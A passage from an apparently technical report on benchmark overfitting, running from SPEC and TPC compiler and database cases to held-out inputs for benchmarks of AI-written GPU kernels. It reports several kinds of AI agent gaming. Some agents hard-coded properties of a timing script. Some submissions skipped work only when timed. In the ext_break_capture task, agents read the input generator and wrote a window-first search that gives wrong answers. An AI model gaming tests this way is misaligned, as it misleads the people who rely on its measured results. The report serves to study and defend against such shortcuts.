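Cache blocking cuts this traffic by working through the matrices in small squares, much as GPU kernels use tiles. With 30 × 30 squares, the program does the same arithmetic but uses each number it fetches in 30 multiplications, so it fetches 1.8 million numbers instead of up to 54 million.

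Several companies bought or developed compiler technology that did this automatically. The textbook supplement compares two versions of a compiler on an IBM Powerstation 550. The enhanced version made matrix300 more than nine times as fast, raising its score to 729.8, but had essentially no effect on eight of the other programs. Scores on the rest of the suite ranged from about 30 to 140. A ninefold gain on one program multiplies the geometric mean of all ten by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25, and the separate mean of the six floating-point programs by 9^(1/6), or about 1.44.

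In the 1992 article *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, Case calls cache blocking legitimate and useful in many settings, and objects only that matrix300 gave it too much weight. The workload was at fault, because few users spent a tenth of their computing time on one line of matrix multiplication.

Case also describes a worse weakness, which was that the input numbers were constants in the program's source code. An aggressive compiler could have worked out most of the answer before the program ran, leaving little to time. SPEC responded by making every program in its 1992 suites read its inputs from disk files. It also dropped matrix300, which by then finished in under six seconds on some machines. Other programs in the suite still included some matrix multiplication.

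Scores fell sharply. IBM's fastest system dropped from 160.9 on the old floating-point suite to 93.6 on the new one, which Slater attributes mainly to the loss of matrix300. That is probably right, but nine of the 14 floating-point programs were new, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of removing matrix300 alone. Sun had never gained as much on matrix300, and its SPARCstation 2 lost only 17%.

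Dropping one program solved the problem only briefly. In August 1995, *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* reported that cleverer compilers had put other small-kernel benchmarks "under attack". The following year, SPEC wrote that it hoped periodic updates would provide a "moving target" and make benchmark-specific optimisation less effective.

SPEC also restricted how testers could compile the programs. Under its current rules, a "base" score must use the same compiler options for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. In the IBM comparison, the enhanced compiler used special options for only matrix300 and one other program, which the rule would forbid for a base score. Testers can still choose different options for each program for a separate "peak" score.

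### The xalancbmk ruling

A more recent case involved 523.xalancbmk, a program in the SPEC CPU 2017 suites which converts XML documents into HTML, text or other XML formats. In 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up this program with a transformation of narrow applicability. SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimisation, but left the old ones in its database with a note explaining the ruling. Tom's Hardware put the number of annotated results at over 2,600 and identified the compiler as Intel's oneAPI DPC++/C++ Compiler.

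SPEC checks each program's output, so the affected runs had to produce acceptable answers on SPEC's inputs. SPEC objected that the speedup would not carry over to other programs. SPEC CPU 2017's Rule 1.4 requires optimisations to "improve performance for a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". In the same rule, SPEC acknowledges that it is sometimes hard to draw an exact line between an optimisation that happens to help its programs and one that targets them.

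The 2017 integer throughput score is a geometric mean over ten programs, which limits how much any one of them can contribute. Making xalancbmk 50% faster would raise the overall score by 4.1%, and doubling its speed would raise it by 7.2%. These gains are much smaller than the matrix300 effect but could still reverse the order of two closely matched processors.

SPEC had published all of these results before it made the ruling. Under its rules, SPEC assumes testers are honest and employs no independent auditor, though members review results before publication. Reviewers can see which compiler and options a tester used, but they can't see as easily what the compiler does internally. The testers may not have known this either. ServeTheHome's early report on the annotations uses a Dell server result as an example, and a server maker can use Intel's compiler without knowing how each optimisation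 works.

### SPEC's new definition

The rules for SPEC CPU 2026, released in May 2026, are meant to make such decisions less subjective. They ban "benchmark specials", which SPEC defines as methods tuned to a SPEC program in a way that doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. The rules give two objective tests, A and B, and then two lists of subjective indicators.

Test A identifies a method as a special if any of these is true:

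- it recognises the benchmark by something specific to SPEC, such as a program name or file path;
- the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, inputs or outputs;
- the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

A method passes Test B if it speeds up at least one piece of independent, real-world code by more than 1.75%. Testers compare the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten runs with it off.

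If a method meets both tests or neither, the judgement depends on the subjective indicators. Preconditions too specific to arise in real programs count against a method. "Magic numbers", such as a fixed loop length, count in its favour if they are close to the best values for at least one real program. Acceptance into a community compiler such as GCC also counts in its favour.

The Intel transformation, as SPEC describes it, appears to fit the third condition of Test A. Under the new rules, its defenders could still look for an independent program that it speeds up by 2%. If they found one, the case would then depend on the subjective indicators.

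Test B is also easy to pass. A method passes if it doubles the speed of a SPEC program and makes one other program 2% faster, and unless someone can show that it meets Test A, it is not a benchmark special. The test can therefore show that some of the gain carries over to other programs, but not that users will get a similar speedup. The 2017 requirement to improve performance for a larger class of programs is missing from the corresponding list in the new rules, which refers instead to the definition of a benchmark special.

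### Several inputs for each program

SPEC also tried to make its workloads harder to target. The committee used several distinct inputs per program more systematically than before, so that an optimisation fitted to one input might not help on the others (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SPEC CPU*). The committee relied heavily on the programs' authors and users to choose realistic inputs.

The committee also disfavoured programs that spend most of their time in a few functions, as matrix300 did. It considered llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, and removed its hand-written processor-specific instructions to make it portable. The portable version spent 95% of its time in one inefficient loop, unlike the version people use, so the committee rejected it.

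The committee checked whether two inputs exercise a program differently by dividing each run into short intervals and counting how often each basic block, a stretch of code without branches, ran in each interval. The program does similar work in intervals with similar counts, so the committee could drop one of two inputs that looked nearly identical. One of the seven inputs to the network simulator 853.ns3 caused far more misses on an AMD processor in the cache for memory-address translation than the others did, so the processor executed fewer instructions per cycle even though the source code was the same.

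If the seven inputs took equally long, an optimisation that doubled the speed of just one would make 853.ns3 7.7% faster and, because the suite has 13 programs, raise the suite's score by about 0.6%. Madhav and colleagues also say that having 52 programs instead of 43 protects against the effect of "cracking" any one of them. But the 52 programs are split among four suites with separate scores, and no score averages more than 14, so the protection is weaker than if one score covered them all.

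SPEC also changed the programs it kept from 2017, which it says have different workloads, newer source code or both. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026), an independent study, reports that the nine programs with familiar names use entirely new code and inputs. Either way, an optimisation tuned to the old code or data may no longer apply. However, the new inputs come with the suite, so compiler writers can study them too.

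SPEC set a timetable for retiring CPU 2017 so that vendors would not keep quoting it, as they did with Dhrystone. Since August 2026, anyone submitting a CPU 2017 result for SPEC's website has had to include a CPU 2026 result. From November, SPEC will accept no more CPU 2017 results for the site.

### The Alberta Workloads

Researchers at the University of Alberta wrote the Alberta Workloads, a set of extra inputs for SPEC CPU 2017 programs. These let other researchers check whether a finding about one of the programs depends on the few inputs that SPEC supplies. The report on xalancbmk, *The 523.xalancbmk_r Benchmark*, covers queries on auction data that list people without a homepage, convert reserve prices to another currency, sort items alphabetically and group customers by income. It examines how much work the program does for each workload, which parts of its code run, how its behaviour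 changes and how different compilers affect it.

These questions matter because a compiler can only speed up code that runs. Grouping customers needs different operations from converting a currency, so the same optimisation may help one query much more than the other. Madhav and colleagues found similar variation within other programs. In 727.cppcheck, which looks for errors in source code, some inputs kept the processor busy calculating, so they would benefit more from faster arithmetic. Others left it waiting for memory and would benefit more from faster memory access. Averaging across inputs makes the overall score depend less on any one of them but hides these differences, so SPEC now includes instructions for creating custom inputs.

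A tester could have checked the Intel transformation directly by compiling xalancbmk with and without it and timing both versions on the extra Alberta queries. A speedup only on SPEC's own inputs would mean that the optimisation depended on the dataset. If every query ran faster, the optimisation could still depend on xalancbmk's code, so the tester would also have to try other XML programs.

### Stored answers in TPC-D

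Database vendors ran into the same problem with queries. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, introduced TPC-D in 1995 to measure how quickly a database could answer complex business questions. It ran 17 queries on a database of customers, orders and suppliers. The queries were public, but each contained parameters, such as a date or a region, with values chosen at random.

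By the late 1990s, database products could do slow calculations in advance and store the results as materialised views. One TPC-D query totals the prices of items shipped up to a given date. In a 100-gigabyte version of the database, answering it directly means reading most of a table with about 600 million rows. But the items shipped on only about 2,500 different days, and the query sorts them into four groups. A database can therefore store totals for each day and group in at most about 10,000 rows, then add up the relevant rows when the query arrives.

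Random parameters don't prevent this, because the stored rows cover every date the benchmark can use. The answers are also correct, as long as the database updates its totals when the data change.

TPC-D's scoring magnified the gain because its single-user speed score used a geometric mean over the 17 queries and two sets of updates. Cutting one query from 100 seconds to 0.1 would multiply that score by 1,000^(1/19), or 1.44, and the same trick worked on many of the queries.

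Companies that run the same reports every night routinely store totals in advance, but this doesn't help an analyst who asks a question nobody anticipated. TPC-D did not specify which kind of user it represented, so in 1999 the TPC replaced it with two benchmarks. TPC-R represented regular reporting and allowed vendors to prepare for known queries. TPC-H represented ad hoc questions and restricted that preparation, for example by limiting which columns a database could index.

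TPC-H's queries, however, are as public as those of TPC-D, and its rules require vendors to prepare the database as if they didn't know them. This prevents the most obvious shortcut, but engineers can still improve the general parts of a database with the 22 published queries in mind. As with SPEC and compilers, it is unclear whether such an improvement also helps with other queries.

Vendors published few results for TPC-R, and the TPC withdrew it in 2005. TPC-H became the standard benchmark. Separating the two benchmarks stopped vendors from presenting the speed of a prepared report as the speed of a new query, but it did not produce a lasting benchmark for reporting, which is also a real use of databases.

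### MLPerf's audit runs

MLPerf Inference measures how fast computer systems run trained neural networks. Its rules prohibit benchmark detection, which means recognising the benchmark and behaving differently because of it. They also prohibit storing queries or results for reuse. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes extra runs that check whether submitted systems comply.

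The benchmark's load generator picks samples at random from a dataset and can pick the same one many times. A system that classifies 50,000 images a second for ten minutes processes 30 million images. If the dataset contains 50,000 images, each appears about 600 times, so a system that stored its answers would need to compute only one in 600.

To detect this, an audit measures speed once on samples that are all different and once on repeated samples. A system that runs much faster on the repeated samples may be storing results. The audit has to allow for some difference in speed, because repetition can also leave data in the processor's cache. The comparison is also easier to interpret when all the samples take the same amount of work. If the repeated sample is a short sentence, for example, a language model will process it faster than average without having stored anything.

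Another check repeats the measurement with different random seeds. In a normal run, the load generator uses a fixed seed, so a submitter could work out the order of the samples in advance and tune the system to it. Such a system should lose its advantage when the order changes. But the new seeds still draw from the same dataset, so a system tuned to the typical length of that dataset's sentences, for example, will be just as fast. Reddi and colleagues also describe replacing the dataset with a custom one, which can expose such tuning.

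MLPerf also records some of a system's answers during a timed run and compares them with its answers from the accuracy test. This can catch a system that skips work only when it is being timed. Some of the GPU submissions that Lin and colleagues examined did this.

An auditor can use any of these checks without finding the shortcut in the code, because a large difference between two runs shows that the speed depends on whatever changed between them. But the ban on stored results means that a system gets no credit for caching that would save its users time.

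### Which remedies need a human judge

| Remedy | Main decision | When people make it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on benchmark specials | Is this optimisation too narrow? | After someone notices it | Narrow methods that nobody notices |
| Retiring a test | Has the test lost its value? | After scores have become distorted | New shortcuts on its replacement |
| TPC-H and TPC-R | What may vendors know in advance? | Before testing | General features tuned to public queries |
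| MLPerf's audit runs | How large a difference is suspicious? | Mostly before testing | Anything the extra runs leave unchanged |

Bans on narrow optimisation rely most on judgement after the fact. Someone has to find the method, establish how it works and persuade a committee that it has little wider use. The xalancbmk ruling came after thousands of results, and SPEC's new tests still leave disputed cases to its committee. But such a ban can cover a trick that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

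Retiring a test is also a judgement after the fact, but nobody has to prove misconduct. SPEC could drop matrix300 while accepting that cache blocking was a good optimisation. The decision affects every vendor equally, including those that never used the optimisation, and new scores can no longer be compared directly with older ones.

The TPC made its main decision in advance by defining two kinds of use and what each allowed. People still have to enforce such rules. Certified auditors review TPC results before publication, while SPEC relies on its members for review.

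MLPerf's extra runs need the least interpretation, because the organisers can choose the comparison and the permitted difference before they see any submission. Someone still has to investigate a surprising result, and the runs test only the changes their designers thought of. The test with repeated samples would not have caught Intel's transformation, which stored no results between runs as far as SPEC's note indicates. A new seed would not have caught it either, because the program reads the same documents every time. Detecting it would have required new documents or a different program.

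## How can a benchmark's workload be made to represent real use?

A measured speedup is more likely to carry over when the benchmark resembles real use in the ways that affect speed. These include input sizes and values, call order, repetition, hardware and concurrency, which is the number of requests a program handles at once. In a language model server, for example, concurrency changes the sizes of the matrix multiplications. The benchmark's designers also need to know what share of the program's total time the benchmarked routine takes.

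### Recording real calls

The most direct method is to run a real program and record the calls it makes. Xing, Zhai and colleagues did this in *FlashInfer-Bench* for the GPU kernels that language models use. They ran models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B in SGLang, a widely used serving engine, with its usual settings. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

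For each kernel, they separated the dimensions that the model fixes from those that depend on traffic. One matrix multiplication in a Qwen model always has N = 128 and K = 2,048, while M varies and was 6 in one recorded call. A kernel can rely on N and K but has to work for any M. Stating this in the task avoids disputes like the one over the 64-channel kernel.

Xing and colleagues then removed calls that closely resembled others in batch size or average sequence length. They saved the actual numbers only where these affect speed or correctness, as in kernels that pick the next token from a probability distribution, and used random numbers elsewhere. The resulting set has 2,474 input cases for 79 kernel tasks.

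Removing duplicates makes a benchmark faster to run, but it also removes information about how often each case occurs. Suppose a server makes 1,000 small calls of 0.01 milliseconds each and one large call of 1 millisecond. After deduplication, the benchmark has one case of each. A kernel that doubles the speed of the large call and leaves the small ones unchanged gets an average speedup of 1.41 on this benchmark (the geometric mean of 2 and 1). The server's total time, however, falls only from 11 to 10.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.05.

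In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted how often each distinct call occurred. Their benchmark covers 47 model architectures, including language, vision and recommendation models. On the 11 models they used to test AI agents, they recorded 12.4 million calls, comprising 87,700 distinct cases. They timed 582 of these, choosing at most five per operation: the smallest, the median and the largest, then the most frequent. This covers a wide range of sizes, though five cases can't reproduce the order of the calls or the work the GPU does between them.

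For SOL-ExecBench, by contrast, Lin and colleagues had a language model extract operations from the source code of 124 AI models. They gave each problem up to about 16 combinations of sizes, typically batch sizes from 1 to 64 and sequence lengths from 128 to 8,192. A model's source code specifies its fixed dimensions but not how often a server receives batches of each size.

### Workloads from real repositories

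Developers of a library such as NumPy can't usually record calls on their users' machines. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues relied instead on the evidence developers give when they propose a faster version of some code.

They started with 96,457 merged pull requests (proposed code changes) from nine Python libraries. They kept the 9,257 that mentioned performance and didn't change any tests, since new tests usually mean new behaviour. Of these, 1,041 had a real change to the code, a working installation and at least one existing test that ran the changed lines. Two of the researchers spent about 200 hours writing a timing script for each, using the developer's own script where they could. In the end, 498 tasks passed the final check for a clear, repeatable speedup.

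Ma and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write timing scripts for these tasks. The human-written scripts showed a larger improvement from the expert's change 76% of the time, and 47% of the model's scripts showed no significant speedup.

This comparison favours the human scripts, because a task entered the benchmark only if its human script had shown a significant speedup. Of the 1,041 tasks with human scripts, 543 (52%) had dropped out by the end of the final check, apparently mostly for lack of such a speedup. The people could also read the developers' discussions, which often included timing code, whereas the model saw only the change and the files it affected. The result is therefore weak evidence that people write better workloads than models, but it suggests that a code change alone often isn't enough to work out which inputs the change was meant to help.

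A larger speedup doesn't make a script more realistic. One NumPy script calls einsum a million times on the same three tiny arrays, the largest of which holds 50 numbers. It may represent a real complaint about small arrays, but it doesn't measure performance on large ones.

Ma and colleagues reply that maintainers often accept changes that help only some inputs. They cite a NumPy change that sped up operations on small arrays but added overhead on large ones, and a pandas change that slowed operations on short tables to fix a slowdown on long ones. But those maintainers had considered both kinds of input and decided which mattered more, while an agent in SWE-fficiency has only one script to judge from. Some agents hard-coded properties of that script. A second script that timed the inputs most likely to become slower would at least measure the slowdown.

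### Timing the whole application

A kernel can be fast on recorded inputs and still make no difference to the program that uses it, so testers have to try it inside that program. Xing and colleagues wrote a tool called apply() that puts kernels into a serving engine without changing the engine's code. Before the server starts, apply() builds an index that lists, for each input shape, the fastest kernel that passed the tests. During service, it looks up the input shape of each call and runs the matching kernel, or the original one if there is no match.

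They tested apply() on a normalisation step in Llama-3.1-8B. The results for a batch size of 64 were:

| Kernel | Time per kernel call | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's own, without apply() | 0.0112 ms | 933 ms |
| Engine's own, through apply() | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

There was no end-to-end gain, because both AI-written kernels were slower than the engine's own. The test shows that apply() adds very little overhead and that slower kernels lead to slower requests. It doesn't establish how much a slower kernel slows a request, because GPT-5's kernel added 2.8 times as much time per call as Gemini's but 24 times as much per request. Each request time is a mean over only four requests, so noise may explain part of the mismatch. Xing and colleagues also report a Gemini kernel for the same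 operation that reached 3.7 times the speed of the engine's library, but they didn't use a faster kernel in this test.

Oliaro and colleagues tested end-to-end speed on a larger scale. They had five AI agents write replacements for kernels that production systems already use, a harder baseline than ordinary PyTorch. Four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels, depending on the agent and the type of task. The researchers then put each agent's winning kernels into 11 complete models and ran them on real requests. With two sets of kernels per agent, there were 110 combinations of kernel set and model, and only 22 ran correctly without changes.

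Most failures with a known cause came from conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or crashes on input shapes that the kernel tests had never produced. In some cases, a kernel for encoding token positions was specialised to a batch size that changes while the model is in use. Other kernel sets ran without crashing but ruined the output, so an image generator produced only textures.

After the researchers removed the kernels that caused crashes or badly corrupted the output, the average end-to-end speedup ranged from 0.96 to 1.25, depending on the agent and kernel set. Gains were largest where the new kernels accounted for most of the running time, reaching 2.2 on the object detector YOLOv10. Language model serving stayed within 6% of its original speed.

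Some kernels also worked separately but not together. When Oliaro and colleagues tested winning kernels for whole layers alongside the same agent's smaller kernels, 26 of 71 gave wrong results. The speedup for one part of YOLOv10 fell from 30.3x to 7.2x. When the agents rewrote the larger kernels around the finished smaller ones, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80.

End-to-end testing also changed the ranking of the agents. On separate kernels, Claude Code matched or beat KDA, an agent that adds planning and review to the same Claude model. But KDA's kernels worked in all 11 complete models, while Claude Code's worked in only 6. Their average speedups in the models where their kernels worked were similar, at 1.13 and 1.09, so the main difference was reliability.

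*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can speed up a whole serving engine rather than separate kernels. Its 54 tasks come from past improvements to vLLM (39 tasks) and SGLang (15). It times each agent's version with the benchmark command from the original pull request, measuring either the wait for the first token or tokens per second. An agent succeeds on speed if its version is faster than the human developer's or within 5% of it. On any task where the developer's own gain was below about 5%, an agent could therefore succeed by changing nothing.

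Nangia and colleagues partly close the gap by having a language model judge whether the agent worked on the right part of the code. Excluding changes that failed this check lowered Claude Code's success rate on vLLM from 56.4% to 46.2%. Some of the excluded changes may still have been useful, because a faster engine helps users wherever the improvement was made, as long as the answers remain accurate.

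vLLM and SGLang do the same job, but agents' results on one didn't predict their results on the other. Claude Code had the highest success rate of four agents on vLLM and the lowest on SGLang, at 26.7%. An agent that used GPT-5 succeeded on 17.9% of vLLM tasks and 86.7% of SGLang tasks. The SGLang rates are rough because there were only 15 tasks, but a difference this large is a reason not to let one application represent a whole category.

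### Measuring the share of running time

Before optimising a kernel, developers can profile the program to see how much time the kernel takes. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and divided the GPU's running time into time spent on work that highly tuned libraries already do and "addressable" time, which AI-written kernels might plausibly reduce.

| Workload | Addressable share | Speedup if this share took no time |
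|---|---|---|
| Llama-based 70B model, inference | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Qwen 14B model, training | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Qwen 14B model, inference | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| DLRM recommender, training | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50, inference | 46.1% | 1.86 |
| ResNet-50, training | 55.3% | 2.24 |
| DLRM recommender, inference | 58.2% | 2.39 |

The last column uses Amdahl's law to give an upper limit on speedup rather than a prediction. The limit assumes that nobody can improve on the tuned libraries, which isn't quite true, as Su and colleagues showed with their matrix multiplication kernels. Agarwal and colleagues profiled each workload at only one batch size and shape, and other sizes would give different shares of runtime.

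For a more realistic estimate, they had a model write kernels for 12 recommender operations. Five were faster than the baseline, with a median speedup of 1.552. Multiplying the addressable share by the success rate and by the time saved per success gives

0.582 × 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 0.086

or a projected saving of 8.6% for recommender inference. Nobody has measured this saving in a running recommender. It also treats success as evenly spread, whereas a single embedding kernel takes 37.4% of the running time. On the same assumptions, the saving would be about 16% if that kernel improved by the median amount and 3% if it didn't improve at all.

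Their projected saving for the 70B language model, 1.32%, appears to use the recommender results too. It would be about 0.6% with the success rate (37%) and median speedup (1.235) they took earlier from KernelBench.

Companies with thousands of servers can use a sampling profiler to measure how much processor time each function takes across all of them. The profiler interrupts machines at random moments and records which function is running. A function that appears in 300 of 10,000 independent samples takes about 3% of processor time, with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Google has published Fleetbench, a suite of small benchmarks for operations its servers use heavily, such as memory allocation and compression. Meta's suite, DCPerf, contains larger applications modelled on its main services. These suites represent their own companies' servers, and a hospital or small business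 may use its computing time very differently.

### Averaging speedups

Even with realistic inputs, the score depends on how the benchmark combines their results. For example, one class of inputs might take 1% of the old running time and become 10 times faster, while the time for the other inputs stays the same.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (10 + 1)/2 | 5.5 |
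| Geometric mean | √(10 × 1) | 3.16 |
| Harmonic mean | 2/(1/10 + 1/1) | 1.82 |
| Speedup in total time | 1/(0.01/10 + 0.99/1) | 1.009 |

Only the last figure describes what users would notice. It is a harmonic mean weighted by old running time, the same formula as for S_D at the start of this report. Choosing a different average in effect assumes a different workload. The unweighted harmonic mean would be right if both classes had taken equal time. The geometric mean would be right if the class with the larger speedup had taken 76% of the time, but that percentage changes with the speedups, so the geometric mean doesn't correspond to any fixed mix of inputs.

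The geometric mean ranks two programs the same way whatever the baseline. It is also a reasonable choice for comparing results across unrelated applications when nobody knows how much each one matters. But it can't estimate the time saved in a particular program.

SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean also implies a workload, one in which every task takes equally long to run after the expert's change. On that workload, the score equals the total running time of the expert's code divided by that of the agent's. If each task takes 1 second with the expert's code, a task that the expert made 100 times faster and the agent didn't speed up takes 100 seconds with the agent's, so a few such tasks can dominate the score.

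FastKernels takes the geometric mean of the speedups in throughput (work completed per second) and latency (the wait for each result). Its highest end-to-end result, 1.25, combines speedups of 1.08 in throughput and 1.44 in latency. A company processing documents overnight would care mostly about throughput, while a chatbot's users would care mostly about latency. The overall ranking also multiplies speedup by average correctness and by the share of models that work, so a broken model lowers an agent's score twice. Oliaro and colleagues acknowledge that these are value judgements and publish the separate figures. Anyone using such a benchmark to choose code can therefore apply their own weights, preferably chosen before seeing the results.

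### Limits of recorded workloads

Real inputs are often private. A company can't publish its customers' conversations, and even its own engineers may not be allowed to keep them. Benchmark designers can use public conversations, as Xing and colleagues did, but a bank's customers may write shorter or more repetitive messages than those in ShareGPT. Designers can also record only the shape, number format and memory layout of each input and fill in the values later, as Oliaro and colleagues do for most kernels. This keeps the contents private but brings back the problems with artificial values. For operations whose work depends on the values, such as sending tokens to different parts of a model, Oliaro and colleagues replay real inputs recorded from public datasets.

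Recordings also go out of date as models, traffic and software change. Oliaro and colleagues found that the speed of their production baselines had shifted by 1% to 9% for the median model over four months. A new kernel that improves language model serving by 6% could therefore lose its advantage through an ordinary software update. Recording again at intervals solves this, but scores from different recordings aren't directly comparable. Xing and colleagues therefore publish fixed versions of their dataset alongside a leaderboard that keeps changing.

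A short recording can also miss rare but slow inputs. If one call in 10,000 takes 1,000 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 9% of the running time, yet a random sample of 100 calls has a 99% chance of missing it. Sampling by running time, as a profiler does, finds such calls much more easily. Including the largest recorded input, as FastKernels does, also helps, but only if the recording lasted long enough to capture a slow call.

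Developers and agents can overfit to a recording of real use as easily as to artificial inputs. Once the 2,474 cases in FlashInfer-Bench are public, an agent can tune a kernel to them and neglect the sizes in between. Xing and colleagues make this harder by keeping some workloads hidden for their leaderboard, but hidden cases from the same ShareGPT recording would still favour code suited to ShareGPT's traffic over code suited to the traffic a particular server receives.

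## How should held-out inputs be drawn, and how many are enough?

Held-out inputs are inputs that a benchmark grades code on but keeps from whoever optimises it. They show whether a speedup carries over to new inputs from the same source, which may be a recording or a random generator. Drawing more inputs won't test the code on a kind that the source never produces, so the choice of source matters at least as much as the number of inputs. How often the optimiser learns its score on them also matters.

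### Two secret seeds

Budanaz and colleagues generate the inputs for their benchmark, HPCAgent-Bench, instead of recording them. For each of its 722 kernels, a file declares the range of every size parameter and any constraints between sizes. The generator picks sizes from these ranges and fills the arrays from three distributions in turn: uniform, normal and lognormal (mostly small positive numbers with a few very large ones). A kernel that works only on special inputs, such as positive-definite matrices, has its own rule for generating them. These inputs vary much more than KernelBench's, which have a fixed shape and uniformly distributed values. For example, a kernel that returned ReLU's input unchanged would fail on the first normally distributed array.

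Two secret seeds determine which inputs are drawn. While an agent works, it can send its code to a scoring tool, which tests the code on inputs from the first seed and returns only a speedup. The final grade uses inputs from the second seed. Budanaz and colleagues recommend letting agents request any number of scores but make only one final submission.

For the final grade, the code must give correct output on every test input, and the harness then times it on several inputs of different sizes. If a kernel has flags that change which code runs, the flags vary across these inputs too. In the experiments, the harness timed most answers on four inputs, with five runs of each. Rotating the array contents between runs also prevents the code from reusing a stored result, as in the s311 case.

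A speedup counts only if it passes the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of the running times, not their size. This suits timing data because an interruption can make one run extremely slow, which would distort an average but moves only one run in a ranking. With five runs of the old code and five of the new, there are 25 ways to pair an old run with a new one. The new code passes if it is slower in at most five of those pairs. If the two versions were equally fast, the new code would still pass about 7.5% of the time, which is within the benchmark's limit of 10%. If the difference doesn't pass, the speedup on that input counts as 1. The harness applies the same rule to slowdowns, and it reset 215 of 8,764 results to 1 in total.

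The test protects against timing noise on the chosen inputs, but not against overfitting to them. Code that wins all 25 comparisons on each of four inputs could still be slower on a fifth. The 10% limit is also lenient, since one of two equally fast programs would pass as faster on about 15% of inputs. This does little harm, because the speedups credited in error would be close to 1.

Automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions (0.5%) for inspection by hand. The checks look for speeds the hardware can't reach, use of a forbidden device, and source code that sleeps, reads timers, opens files or loads other code while running. The 0.5% doesn't measure how often workload overfitting occurs, because some flagged code may be legitimate, and the checks can miss code that relies on a pattern in the generated inputs but looks ordinary and runs at a believable speed.

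### A second machine

Hardware can be held out as well as inputs. Budanaz and colleagues gave agents loop-optimisation tasks, and the agents wrote their code for an AMD MI300A, a chip that combines ordinary processor cores with a GPU. The researchers then regraded the code on an Nvidia GH200, which has 72 Arm cores and an H100 GPU, and timed the baseline again on that machine. HIP and Triton in the table are languages for GPU code.

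| Language | Skipped as device-specific | Correct, among the rest | Rank correlation of speedups | Average speedup, new machine ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| HIP | 25% | 95% | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Triton | 4% | 98% | 0.95 | 1.09 |

The percentages of correct answers leave out code that uses instructions or features specific to the first machine. If a user needed one version for both machines, those answers would fail too, and only about 70% of the C answers would work on both.

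The rank correlations show that tasks with large speedups on one machine tended to have large speedups on the other. They don't show that the speedups stayed the same size, because halving every speedup would leave the ranking unchanged. The average speedups rose, and for C, Budanaz and colleagues attribute this to the answers using 72 cores better than the baseline does. A weaker baseline on the new machine can therefore hide a loss from tuning to the old one. The result is still encouraging, because code tuned too closely to the MI300A would probably have disrupted the ranking.

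### Agents that read the generator

The search task mentioned earlier, in which agents could read the input generator, is called ext_break_capture. It asks for the first number in an array that exceeds a threshold K, and for its position. The generator always placed the only match between 40% and 70% of the way through, and the twelve answers that relied on this worked as follows:

```
find_first(a, K):
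    search from 40% to 70% of the array
    if a match is there:
        return the first one found
    search the whole array
```

If the match is equally likely to be anywhere in that window, an ordinary search reads 55% of the array on average before reaching it. This one reads 15%, so it does 3.7 times less work. But the task requires the first match, so the search must also check the 40% before the window, which brings the total back to 55% and removes the saving.

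More inputs from this generator would not expose the error, and neither would moving the single match to a random position. If the match fell outside the window, the code would search the whole array and still find it, only more slowly. The code fails when the window contains a match and there is another one earlier in the array. Arrays of ordinary random numbers would have exposed this at once, because if one number in ten exceeds K, the first match nearly always comes within the first few dozen elements.

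The hidden generator that did expose the shortcut plants an earlier match in every array. Using it, Budanaz and colleagues rejected 33 of 84 graded answers to this task for missing that match. Qwen3.8-27B searched the window first in 7 of its 12 final answers and Kimi-K2.7 did so in 5 of its 9, while OSS-120B never did in 15 answers. In another set of runs graded with the hidden generator, all seven answers were correct, with speedups of 2.6 to 56, so the shortcut was not the only way to get a large speedup.

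Held-out inputs are also useless if the correct output hardly depends on them. Budanaz and colleagues checked the tasks they had taken from older benchmarks and found 18 on which code that ignored its input had passed. On 14 KernelBench problems, such code still passes the four-version test by Zhang and colleagues, probably because the output changes by less than the permitted error. Anyone drawing held-out inputs can easily check for this by submitting a program that returns the same answer every time.

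### Other ways to hold inputs back

When Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up matrix multiplication in Gemini training, its engineers collected the input shapes that users of the kernel had run and split them in half. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for picking tile sizes by measuring speed on one half, and the engineers tested the finished rule on the other. Changing the tiles doesn't change the mathematics, so they mainly had to check speed. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with one written by experts. That average covers all the kernels, and there are no separate figures for each half, so it doesn't show whether the speedup was smaller on the held-out shapes.

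Unlike generated shapes, real ones don't require anyone to guess which sizes users need. But splitting them in half makes for an easy test if the same neural network contributes similar shapes to both halves. Good results would then show that the rule works for other layers of the same networks, but not necessarily for next year's networks. Splitting by user or by date would be a harder test. Google DeepMind came closer to a split by date when AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The search used historical workloads, the test used unseen recent ones, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain.

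Few benchmarks of AI-written code grade on held-out inputs. In a comparison with 19 others, Budanaz and colleagues list five that hide the inputs used for grading. Only two of those, AlgoTune and GSO, grade on inputs that play no part in the optimisation. This matters because an agent that keeps receiving scores on hidden inputs can tune its code to them without seeing them.

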